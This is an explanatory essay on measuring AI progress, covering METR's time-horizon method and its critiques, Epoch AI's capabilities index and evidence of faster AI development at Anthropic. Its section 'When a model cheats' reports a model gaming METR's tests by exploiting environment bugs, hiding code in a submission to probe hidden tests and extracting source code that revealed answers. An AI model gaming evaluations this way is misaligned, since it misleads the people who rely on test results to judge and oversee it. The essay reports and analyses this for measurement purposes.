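Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length in human minutes. Stronger models have a higher *a*. The slope *b* is how much the logit falls each time task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the logit is zero, *t* = 2^(*a*/*b*). Each task from a large family of similar problems gets less weight, because it adds less independent information.

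Suppose a model has *a* = 6 and *b* = 0.75.

| Task length in human time | 16 min | 64 min | 71 min | 256 min | 1,024 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 1.5 | 1.39 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Chance of success | 95% | 82% | 80% | 50% | 18% |

The model's 50% horizon is 256 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. If a better model has the same slope and an *a* of 6.75, both figures double, to 512 and 142 minutes. A steady yearly gain in logits therefore makes the horizon double at regular intervals.

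Thomas Kwa, a lead author on METR's original paper, listed common misreadings of the measure in a January 2026 note for METR. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can work alone for four hours, since models usually finish these tasks much faster than people. It also doesn't mean people can hand over every task shorter than four hours. The model in the table fails nearly one in five tasks that take a person an hour.

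METR estimates its margin of error by drawing random samples from its own task families, tasks and attempts, refitting the curve to each sample, and reporting the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. The fitting doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth on METR's chart is an empirical finding, not an assumption of the method. Nguyen and Fithian make this point and don't dispute the growth.

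### Why horizons might grow exponentially

One explanation treats a long task as a chain of independent steps in which a single mistake fails the whole task, like the 50-step task under all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each step right with probability *q*, its chance of finishing falls to 50% at ln 0.5 / ln *q* steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | 99% | 99.5% | 99.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
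| Steps at which success falls to 50% | 69 | 138 | 277 |
| Steps at which success falls to 80% | 22 | 45 | 89 |

For small error rates, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If a developer halved the error rate every few months, the horizon would grow exponentially.

This chain-of-steps model predicts that the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, whatever the error rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of almost 11. Success therefore falls much more gradually with task length than the model predicts.

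Steps of unequal difficulty can explain part of the gap. If a model errs once in 1,000 steps on half of its tasks and once in 50 on the other half, its overall success rate falls to 80% at 23 steps and to 50% at 111, a ratio of nearly 5. Some long tasks are mostly routine, and some short ones contain a step the model can't do.

The chain model also assumes that every mistake is final, but a coding agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the fault. If a model errs on 1% of steps but catches and repairs half of those errors, its horizon is 138 steps instead of 69. If it repairs 90% of them, the horizon is about 690 steps, and repairing 95% doubles that. A company could therefore lengthen its models' horizons a great deal by teaching them to check their work, even if they still made mistakes just as often.

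A second explanation does not involve steps. METR's tasks span about sixteen doublings of length, from one second to 20 hours. Suppose a designer spreads the tasks equally across these doublings, and models can do every task up to some length and none beyond it. Each doubling then holds about 6% of the tasks. A model that scores 6 points higher than its predecessor has a horizon twice as long, so a linear rise in scores makes the horizon grow exponentially. On this account, the exponential trend is a steady rise in scores converted into hours, and it needs no special cause.

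A model that can do every task up to an hour, and none longer, has a one-hour horizon however many tasks the designer puts at each length. In this idealized case, at least, the spacing of tasks changes the raw score but not the horizon, so it would be wrong to conclude that METR created the exponential by its choice of tasks. But the second explanation does remove a reason to expect the trend to continue. A forecaster who accepts only that scores rise steadily has just the past record to go on, and can't base a forecast on whether developers will keep halving the error rate, as the chain-of-steps explanation allows.

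Both explanations treat each doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty, which seems to be false for part of the range.

### Human time and AI difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's equation with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. All 26 models share this curve, which can only rise or stay level. In a fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, which human time only partly predicts, and repeated attempts by the same model at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

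Over most of the range, difficulty for AI rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but the curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes an engineer 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's approach did.

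To see how large the effect could be, suppose that difficulty rises one fifth as fast per doubling of task length inside the flat region as outside it, a fraction chosen only for illustration. The gain in ability that takes a model from 2 minutes to 30 inside the region would then take it from 30 minutes to 52 beyond it.

This finding weakens one simple argument that the acceleration is a measurement effect. METR estimates that GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023 and that OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes at the end of 2024. Most of that growth fell within the flat region, where doubling the horizon takes less improvement, while growth since then has been above 30 minutes. Correcting for the flat region would therefore shrink the earlier gains but not the later ones, making recent progress look faster by comparison.

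Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to using human time as the unit soon after METR introduced it. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises METR's problems as diverse and carefully vetted. One asks for code that processes payments and avoids duplicates across time zones and currencies. The problem has a 3,000-word specification and took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. But Marcus calls it a flawed premise to rate a problem's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and then to rate an AI by how long people take on the problems it solves half the time.

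Nguyen and Fithian's results support a milder version of the complaint, since the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI well across METR's whole range of tasks but poorly within one part of it. Kwa's note for METR discusses a harder case, SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation there between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why the correlation is missing.

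### From four minutes to sixteen hours

Lee lists METR's estimates for most of the models below. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Kwa, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Late 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
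| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older suite) | Late 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Roughly 16 hours | – |

The intervals have widened as the models have improved. METR can estimate a horizon precisely only if the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, but no task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of METR's longest task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated.

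That margin is consistent with very different rates of progress. Assuming GPT-5's horizon is exactly 3 hours, the doubling time between it and Opus 4.6 is about eight months if Opus 4.6's true horizon is 5 hours, and about six weeks if it is 66 hours. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because the same sample of tasks affects both, but Kwa still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last record.

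METR's changes to its tasks have also changed its chart. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite from about 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR (2026) then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Although the models had not changed, the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the GPT-4 version, which amounts to one to two extra doublings. However, most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals.

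In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting software, which had penalized steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too shallow. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the model's curve starts high and falls to 50% near the suite's longest tasks. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which gives a longer horizon. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. It also raised the 80% horizons.

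Alexander Barry, who described the mistake in a research note for METR, also tested how much the other choices matter. He changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This made the results strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and METR's equation can fit those failures only by making the whole curve shallower. Without them, the curve can stay high for longer and then drop steeply, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

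He then fitted about a dozen alternative curves. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable curves differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. A version of METR's equation in which all models share one slope best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. When Nguyen and Fithian repeated that comparison, the shared-slope version beat METR's original method on all but one of twelve measures.

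The choice of tasks made a bigger difference. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks and asked that nobody train on them. Most models' horizons stay about the same without these public tasks, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five long machine-learning engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry thinks the scores are legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few long tasks can change a horizon.

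The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual engineers' times lie within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Barry's rough correction would reduce frontier 50% horizons by about 30%, although he can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. Capping all tasks at eight hours reduces recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

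Most of these adjustments lower the newest 50% horizons more than the older ones, so they make the last part of the chart less steep. With only the private tasks, the doubling time from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 would be nearly five months instead of three. Progress would still be fast, but much of the apparent speed-up over the longer trend would disappear.

### When a model cheats

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in the summer of 2026 and found that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in a preliminary submission to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR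 detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on its standard agent harness.

A tester can count a cheated attempt as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success, and the choice changes the measured horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a given length, and solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester drops the cheated attempts, and 70% if they count as successes. The lowest and highest rates differ by 1.25 logits. If the same difference applied at every length, it would multiply the horizon by 3.2 at a slope of 0.75, and by nearly 9 at the shallower slope of about 0.4 that Opus 4.5's two horizons imply.

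None of these rules is clearly right. Counting every attempt that involves cheating as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out overstates the ability of a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. Counting them as successes measures how well the model satisfies the scoring program rather than whether it produces working software. METR adds that the prompts in its test setup can influence how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate may partly reflect the setup.

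### Whose hours, and what kind of work

Witkin is a sharper critic than Marcus. His *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He argues that the human baseline comes from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers, and that the tasks are contrived.

In a note for METR, Kwa concedes part of the first point. The engineers were skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, but the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Using faster engineers would shorten every task's measured length and every model's horizon. But averaging times in the ordinary way would lengthen tasks by about 25%, and so would counting a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours.

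METR's main defense is that such errors matter little for the trend. If every engineer had worked twice as fast, GPT-4's horizon would be 2 minutes instead of 4 and Opus 4.6's would be 6 hours instead of 12, but the ratio between them, and therefore the doubling time, would be the same. Kwa says METR most wanted to estimate the long-run slope, not the horizon of any one model.

The defense works only if the error is about the same at every task length. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, not measured ones. Suppose METR overestimated the human time by a factor of two for every task above three hours and got the shorter ones right. Over the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time would rise only slightly, from 4.7 months to 5.4. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, it would rise from three months to six. Doubtful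 human times are therefore a much stronger objection to claims that the trend has recently steepened than to METR's long-run trend, which they barely affect.

Witkin mostly quotes METR itself to argue that its tasks are unrealistic. The original paper listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. A program has to be able to score every task, which excludes work that needs judgment about what a good answer is. The model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to economize on a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake severely.

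Kwa accepts these limits and adds that companies can train on any task a computer can grade. To avoid overstating real performance, a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training exercises, and he thinks such a benchmark would be hard to build. METR's *Notes* list a related result from March 2026, which found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written repairs that pass the automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified.

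If METR's tasks were always easier than real work by the same factor, its doubling time would still be correct. The trend is misleading if that factor grows, which could happen as companies train more heavily on tasks that computers can grade. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the factor is growing, based on data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google.

### A coin toss, four in five, or better than people

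After METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, some forecasters worried that the model had "broken" the chart because it solved nearly every task in the suite. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95%.

Which success rate to use depends on how serious a failure is. A model that succeeds half the time can be useful to someone who can easily check its answers. Five independent attempts by such a model would produce at least one success 97% of the time, although in practice a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Kwa writes that when mistakes are serious and hard to spot, a model may need a success rate above 98% before automating the task is worthwhile.

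The success rate used also affects how fast progress looks. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as older models', according to The Decoder. Part of that contrast came from the penalty METR later removed, which had lengthened strong models' 50% horizons and shortened all models' 80% horizons.

Marcus is right that an 80% horizon of an hour or two lies well inside METR's range, but METR gets its 50% and 80% horizons from the same two-parameter curve. A model that improves only on the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement makes its curve shallower. METR can't currently measure a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than METR now has in total. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults, since a suite with 2% faulty tasks would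 cap every model's success rate at 98% and make its 99% horizon zero.

A fixed success rate also doesn't account for human failures. The human-relative horizon is the longest task on which a model succeeds at least as often as METR's engineers did. In METR's data, this measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon.

The slopes of the curves can produce a difference of that size. If the engineers' success follows logit(*p*) = 3 − 0.3 × log₂(*t*), their curve crosses that of the earlier model, with *a* = 6 and *b* = 0.75, at 102 minutes. Raising the model's *a* by 0.75 doubles its 50% horizon but moves the crossing point to 322 minutes, more than three times as long. When two lines have similar slopes, a small upward shift in one moves their crossing point a long way. To turn a doubling time of 6.8 months into 1.9, the engineers' curve would need to be 72% as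 steep as the model's.

So the result depends on how often the engineers failed long tasks, and why. Kwa says they often failed for irrelevant reasons, which is why METR left their failures out when estimating task lengths. If competent, motivated engineers would instead succeed 95% of the time at any length, the example model would match them only up to 16 minutes, and the same gain in *a* would raise that to 32 minutes. The human-relative horizon would then double exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. The 1.9-month figure is therefore poor evidence of faster progress unless better human data confirm that skilled people become that much less reliable on longer tasks.

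### The November 2026 update

METR's regular series of time horizons stopped in May with Claude Mythos Preview. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new suite includes far longer tasks than before, as well as more open-ended ones. Some abilities have kept improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. The likely reason is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success and is hard to use when success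 is vague or takes months to confirm.

The longer tasks address the ceiling problem, but their lengths are estimates. Barry found that a single expert estimate for the older tasks had an 80% chance of being within a factor of four of the true length. If the same holds for the longer tasks, one estimated at 100 hours could easily take 25 hours or 400. Averaging over many tasks reduces this random error, but it doesn't correct for experts consistently overestimating or underestimating how long big projects take.

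In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tasks and said the results didn't surprise him. To put this kind of work on its chart, METR would first have to choose a pass mark, and the horizon would then depend on how strict the judges are as well as on what the models can do.

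## Indices that combine many benchmarks

METR's chart lost precision when it ran out of hard enough tasks, and a single benchmark runs out much sooner. An index avoids this by combining many tests. As models outgrow one test, harder ones replace it, and the scores of models that took both show how much harder the new test is. Examiners compare students who sat different papers in the same way. The method is the item response theory behind Tests A and B, with one more parameter.

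### Three models and two tests

The formula is

*p* = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *p* is the expected score, σ is the logistic curve, *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the test's difficulty. The added parameter, the slope *a*, sets how sharply the score rises as ability passes the difficulty. (METR's equation uses *a* and *b* for other things.) Tests A and B had a slope of 1.

Suppose that model X takes only an easy test, model Z takes only a hard one, and model Y takes both. Both tests have a slope of 1.

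| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | – |
| Model Y | 88% | 12% |
| Model Z | – | 50% |

X scored 50% on the easy test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, which can be set to 0. Y scored 88% on the easy test, so its ability is 2 logits higher. Y scored 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 2 logits above Y's ability, at 4. Z scored 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 4. The formula therefore places X and Z 4 logits apart, although they never took the same test, and predicts that X would score 2% on the hard test and Z 98% on the easy one.

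The estimate of Z's ability depends on Y's score on the hard test. If Y had scored 27% instead of 12%, that test's difficulty would be 3, and so would Z's ability. The estimate depends just as much on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 0.5, Y's 12% would put Y 4 logits below the test's difficulty instead of 2, and Z's ability would be 6.

Four scores aren't enough to estimate the slopes. The example has seven unknowns: three abilities, two difficulties and two slopes. Choosing a zero point and a unit removes two of them, which leaves five. If X and Z also took the tests they skipped, there would be six scores, enough to estimate all five unknowns with one score left over as a check.

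On a real chart, older models mostly have scores from easy tests and newer ones from hard tests. If the fitted slopes for the hard tests are too low, the chart will overstate the newest models' lead, and that error alone will bend the trend upward.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., November 2025) describes the method behind the ECI. Item response theory normally assigns a difficulty to each question, but Epoch AI assigns one difficulty and one slope to each benchmark. For benchmarks where guessing can produce correct answers, it raises the curve's floor from zero to the guessing rate. Epoch AI reports that the original work combined around 40 benchmarks and estimated the abilities of around 200 models. The method needs few resources because it reuses published scores. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the work and collaborated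 on it.

By late 2026 the index covered 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets their relative difficulty by comparing the results of models that have taken more than one of them, as Y did in the example. The regular edition leaves out models with fewer than four scores, because a model with only one or two connects the benchmarks only weakly.

The index's scale is arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two anchors determine every other score. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about 13 points on the index, but about 0.6 in the paper's original units. Calling 174 "3% better" than 169 would therefore be meaningless. The ratio between growth rates in two periods doesn't depend on the anchors, though, because changing them multiplies both rates by the same factor.

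In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method of calculating scores, which starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows it as scores come in. Mantell and Stewart write that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average. The new method also gives the probability that one model is better than another. GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being better than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being better than Claude Fable 5.1.

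Combining benchmarks does not remove their faults. If a company trains its model to do well on particular tests in an index, the model's index score rises too. Epoch AI also concedes that a single number oversimplifies a model's ability.

### Would the index notice an acceleration?

Epoch AI hoped the index could give early warning if AI systems began to speed up AI research. To test this, its researchers created artificial data in which the pace of progress doubled on a set date, then ran the method on the data. Epoch AI reported that the method reliably detected the doubling within two to three months.

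If progress doubled from 15 points a year to 30, a model released three months later would be less than 4 points above the old trend, and the 90% interval for one frontier score extends about 3 points either way. Detecting the change that quickly requires several strong releases in a short time, or records that stay very close to the trend line. The speed of progress in the artificial data also changes on a single day, and Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration might be gradual.

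The method has been less precise on real data. Epoch AI's best estimate for the break in the index is 8 April 2024, but its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The method may detect a change quickly and still be unable to date it to within a year.

### Eight points a year, then fifteen

The April 2024 date comes from an analysis of 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch AI kept the 17 that had set a record on release and fitted two straight lines that meet at a kink. It tried 5,000 dates for the kink and chose the one that gave the smallest errors. The slope was 8.3 points a year before the kink and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

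A line with a kink always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two with AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalize each extra parameter and for which lower values are better. The kinked line scored 43.6 on AIC, against 48.8 for the straight line, and 47.0 on BIC, against 50.4. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, the kinked line scored better in 90% of the samples on AIC and about 80% on BIC. Epoch AI did not test a smooth exponential curve in this analysis, though it later compared more shapes.

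In the scores that Epoch AI published with the analysis, the series of record scores can be divided into three stretches: before GPT-4, from GPT-4 to the April 2024 kink, and after the kink.

| From | To | Points gained | Months | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 21.8 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 1.5 | 13 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 26.7 | 19 | 17 |

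The record rose as fast before GPT-4 as it did after April 2024. The average of 8 points a year combines a fast stretch up to GPT-4 with a year in which hardly any model beat it. The early scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI warns against relying on those from before 2023. Gopher, a DeepMind model, scores 104, with a 90% interval from 82 to 110. But even if Gopher's true score was 110, the record rose by about 13 points a year up to GPT-4, compared with 1.4 points in the year after.

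So the acceleration in April 2024 is partly the end of a standstill. It can still be real, and Epoch AI found that dropping the pre-2023 models changed its conclusions little. But readers who take 8 points a year as the normal speed of AI will find 15 more surprising than the record justifies.

### Reasoning models and Claude Fable 5.2

Epoch AI's later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, fits two lines instead of looking for a kink. One covers the non-reasoning models that set records, starting with GPT-4, and the other covers the reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. The non-reasoning line rises 6 points a year and the reasoning line 14. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

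From September 2024 to June 2026, the reasoning line is straight, and thirteen consecutive record scores stay close to it. The best public score did not rise at an increasing rate on this scale during those 21 months, whatever help AI systems gave their developers.

Two later record scores were above the trend line. The line predicts 165.3 for early September 2026, while Mantell and Stewart give GPT-6 Astra's score as 169. For the week in which Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the line predicts 168.0, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1, and Fable 5.2 scored 174. On the old trend, a model would have reached that score around April 2027, five months later.

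Mantell and Stewart call the score just one data point, and its position at the very edge of the range supports their caution. One new record in twenty should land above the range by chance. The line is also based on scores from before the change to the Bayesian method, and a one-point shift matters for a score this close to the edge. Two records in a row above the line are better evidence than one, though Astra's was well inside its range.

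The recent rate of increase depends on the starting point. From Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, the record rose 11.5 points, or about 27 points a year. Starting from GPT-5.5 Pro in April, the rate is 22 a year, and starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, it is 19. All three rates are above 14 points a year, but none of the periods is long enough to distinguish a steeper trend from a single large jump.

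### An axis with no natural unit

Everything so far assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of ability at every level. Unlike a minute or a kilogram, a point on the ECI has no definition independent of the data. Its size depends on the formula that Epoch AI chose, and another formula can fit the data equally well.

Suppose a model's ability *θ* rises by 1 every year, and a test has difficulty *b* = 2 and slope *a* = 1. If we convert ability to a new scale, *φ* = e^*θ*, and difficulty in the same way, *β* = e^*b*, the expected score is *p* = *φ*^*a* / (*φ*^*a* + *β*^*a*).

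| Year | Ability on the first scale, *θ* | Ability on the new scale, *φ* | Expected score on either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 3 | 2 | 7.4 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 20.1 | 73% |
| 5 | 4 | 54.6 | 88% |

Progress is linear on the first scale and exponential on the new one, but both scales predict the same score for every model on every test. No benchmark result, however precise, could therefore show which scale is right.

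The ECI can be rescaled in the same way. If Epoch AI counted every 15 points above GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127 as 8, the April 2024 kink would disappear and the record scores would follow one straight line. The formula behind the index would have to change at 127, making each test's curve steeper above that level. The usual formula is much simpler, which is a fair reason to prefer it, but that doesn't establish that equal distances on its scale represent equal gains in anything people care about.

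Defenders of such indices reasonably reply that a fixed scale still allows fair comparisons between models, because any distortion in the scale affects them all.

Two companies' speeds can be compared when they climb through the same part of the scale. OpenAI went from 142.7 with o1 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in just under eight months, and Anthropic went from 143.0 with Claude Opus 4 to 150.0 with Claude Opus 4.5 in about six. Anthropic covered nearly the same range in less time, and stretching or squeezing the axis between 143 and 150 would not change that.

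Claims of acceleration compare two periods, and a fixed scale does not protect that comparison from distortion. Because AI keeps improving, each period covers a different part of the scale. The slow year after GPT-4 lies between 126 and 127, and the fast stretch lies above that range. A distortion that affects only the higher part changes the ratio between their rates of progress.

The index also predicts test results. Epoch AI publishes curves, fitted to actual results, that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. Some forecasters use index scores to predict METR's time horizons too. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* does this for two Claude models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the index gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon,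 from 12 hours to 87. METR estimated roughly 16 hours for Mythos Preview, but its tasks only go up to about that length, so the forecast remains untested.

Good predictions show that one number captures much of what makes models differ, but not that the unit is right, because the stretched scale in the example predicts exactly the same scores. A second scale that was built differently and showed the same bend at the same time would be better evidence for the unit. METR's logarithm of human working time is such a scale, and Epoch AI lists both measures for many of the same models.

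| | GPT-4 to o1 (21 months) | o1 to GPT-5 (8 months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, points a year | 9.3 | 12.1 | 1.3 times |
| METR horizon, doublings a year | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 times |

For the same three models on the same dates, both scales show faster progress after o1, but the speedup is larger on METR's measure than on the ECI. Over longer periods, the ECI shows the larger speedup. Epoch AI finds a 90% acceleration on the ECI, starting in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration on METR's measure, starting in October 2024.

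So the reply partly succeeds. Two scales with different origins both show progress speeding up in 2024 or 2025, and anyone who dismisses this has to explain why both are distorted in the same direction. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Estimates range from 1.3 to 1.9 for the same models over the same years, and much of that difference could come from the choice of scale. Any claim that the pace of progress has "doubled" is subject to this uncertainty as well as the statistical uncertainty.

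### Anthropic's version of the index

Since Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has reported its own version of the ECI, the AECI (Anthropic ECI), in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models. According to hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview card, the AECI applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have scores on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the AECI and the ECI are not directly comparable.

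Scores also depend on which tests are included. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 for earlier launches, and that all the values on Anthropic's chart shifted slightly. Its writer, who now works on Epoch AI's index, had to recalculate how the AECI relates to METR's horizons.

Three accounts of Mythos Preview range from no acceleration to a quadrupling of the pace of progress, largely because people converted between scales and drew the earlier trend differently. Forecasting AI Futures interpreted the model's jump on Anthropic's index as more than eight months of progress in two months. Todd wrote that the model looked like six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's scale, while outsiders thought it was on trend on Epoch AI's. A reader commented on Todd's post that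 both readings came from the same data points.

Todd also listed explanations for the jump that don't imply a lasting acceleration. It could have been a fluke, or Anthropic, which had been behind on the ECI, might have caught up. Anthropic might also have used far more computing power than usual for this model, which cost users about five times as much as its predecessor. That would bring future progress forward without changing the longer trend.

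### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR could test some of these explanations in its assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and was published on 5 November, because it had data that outsiders lack. According to the list of sources that Zvi reproduces, Anthropic provided AECI scores and benchmark results for unreleased models, figures for training compute, and records of gains in algorithmic efficiency. METR also saw staff surveys and data on the amount of code written and spending on AI agents, and it held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

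The main result, a 1.9-times acceleration (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), was measured on the AECI. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's plainer statement that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as from October 2023 to October 2025.

METR's overall judgment is deliberately less precise than the index result. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The 95% interval covers only the statistical error in the index, while this wider range also allows for evidence that doesn't fully agree. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's summary in German, reports that the team still disagrees internally, but that most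 of those who worked on the project hold this view. They had initially expected no large acceleration, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growth in computing power.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, which weakens Todd's suggestion that one unusually large training run explains the jump. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though Infobae reports that METR considers that number very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. If the pace rose only to 1.3, the same share would mean that AI raised the old pace by about a quarter. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

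The staff surveys give much larger numbers. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR gives these answers little weight. This is consistent with its earlier position, because in May METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and criticized its survey for its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company, because a person who works 12 times as fast on some tasks may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

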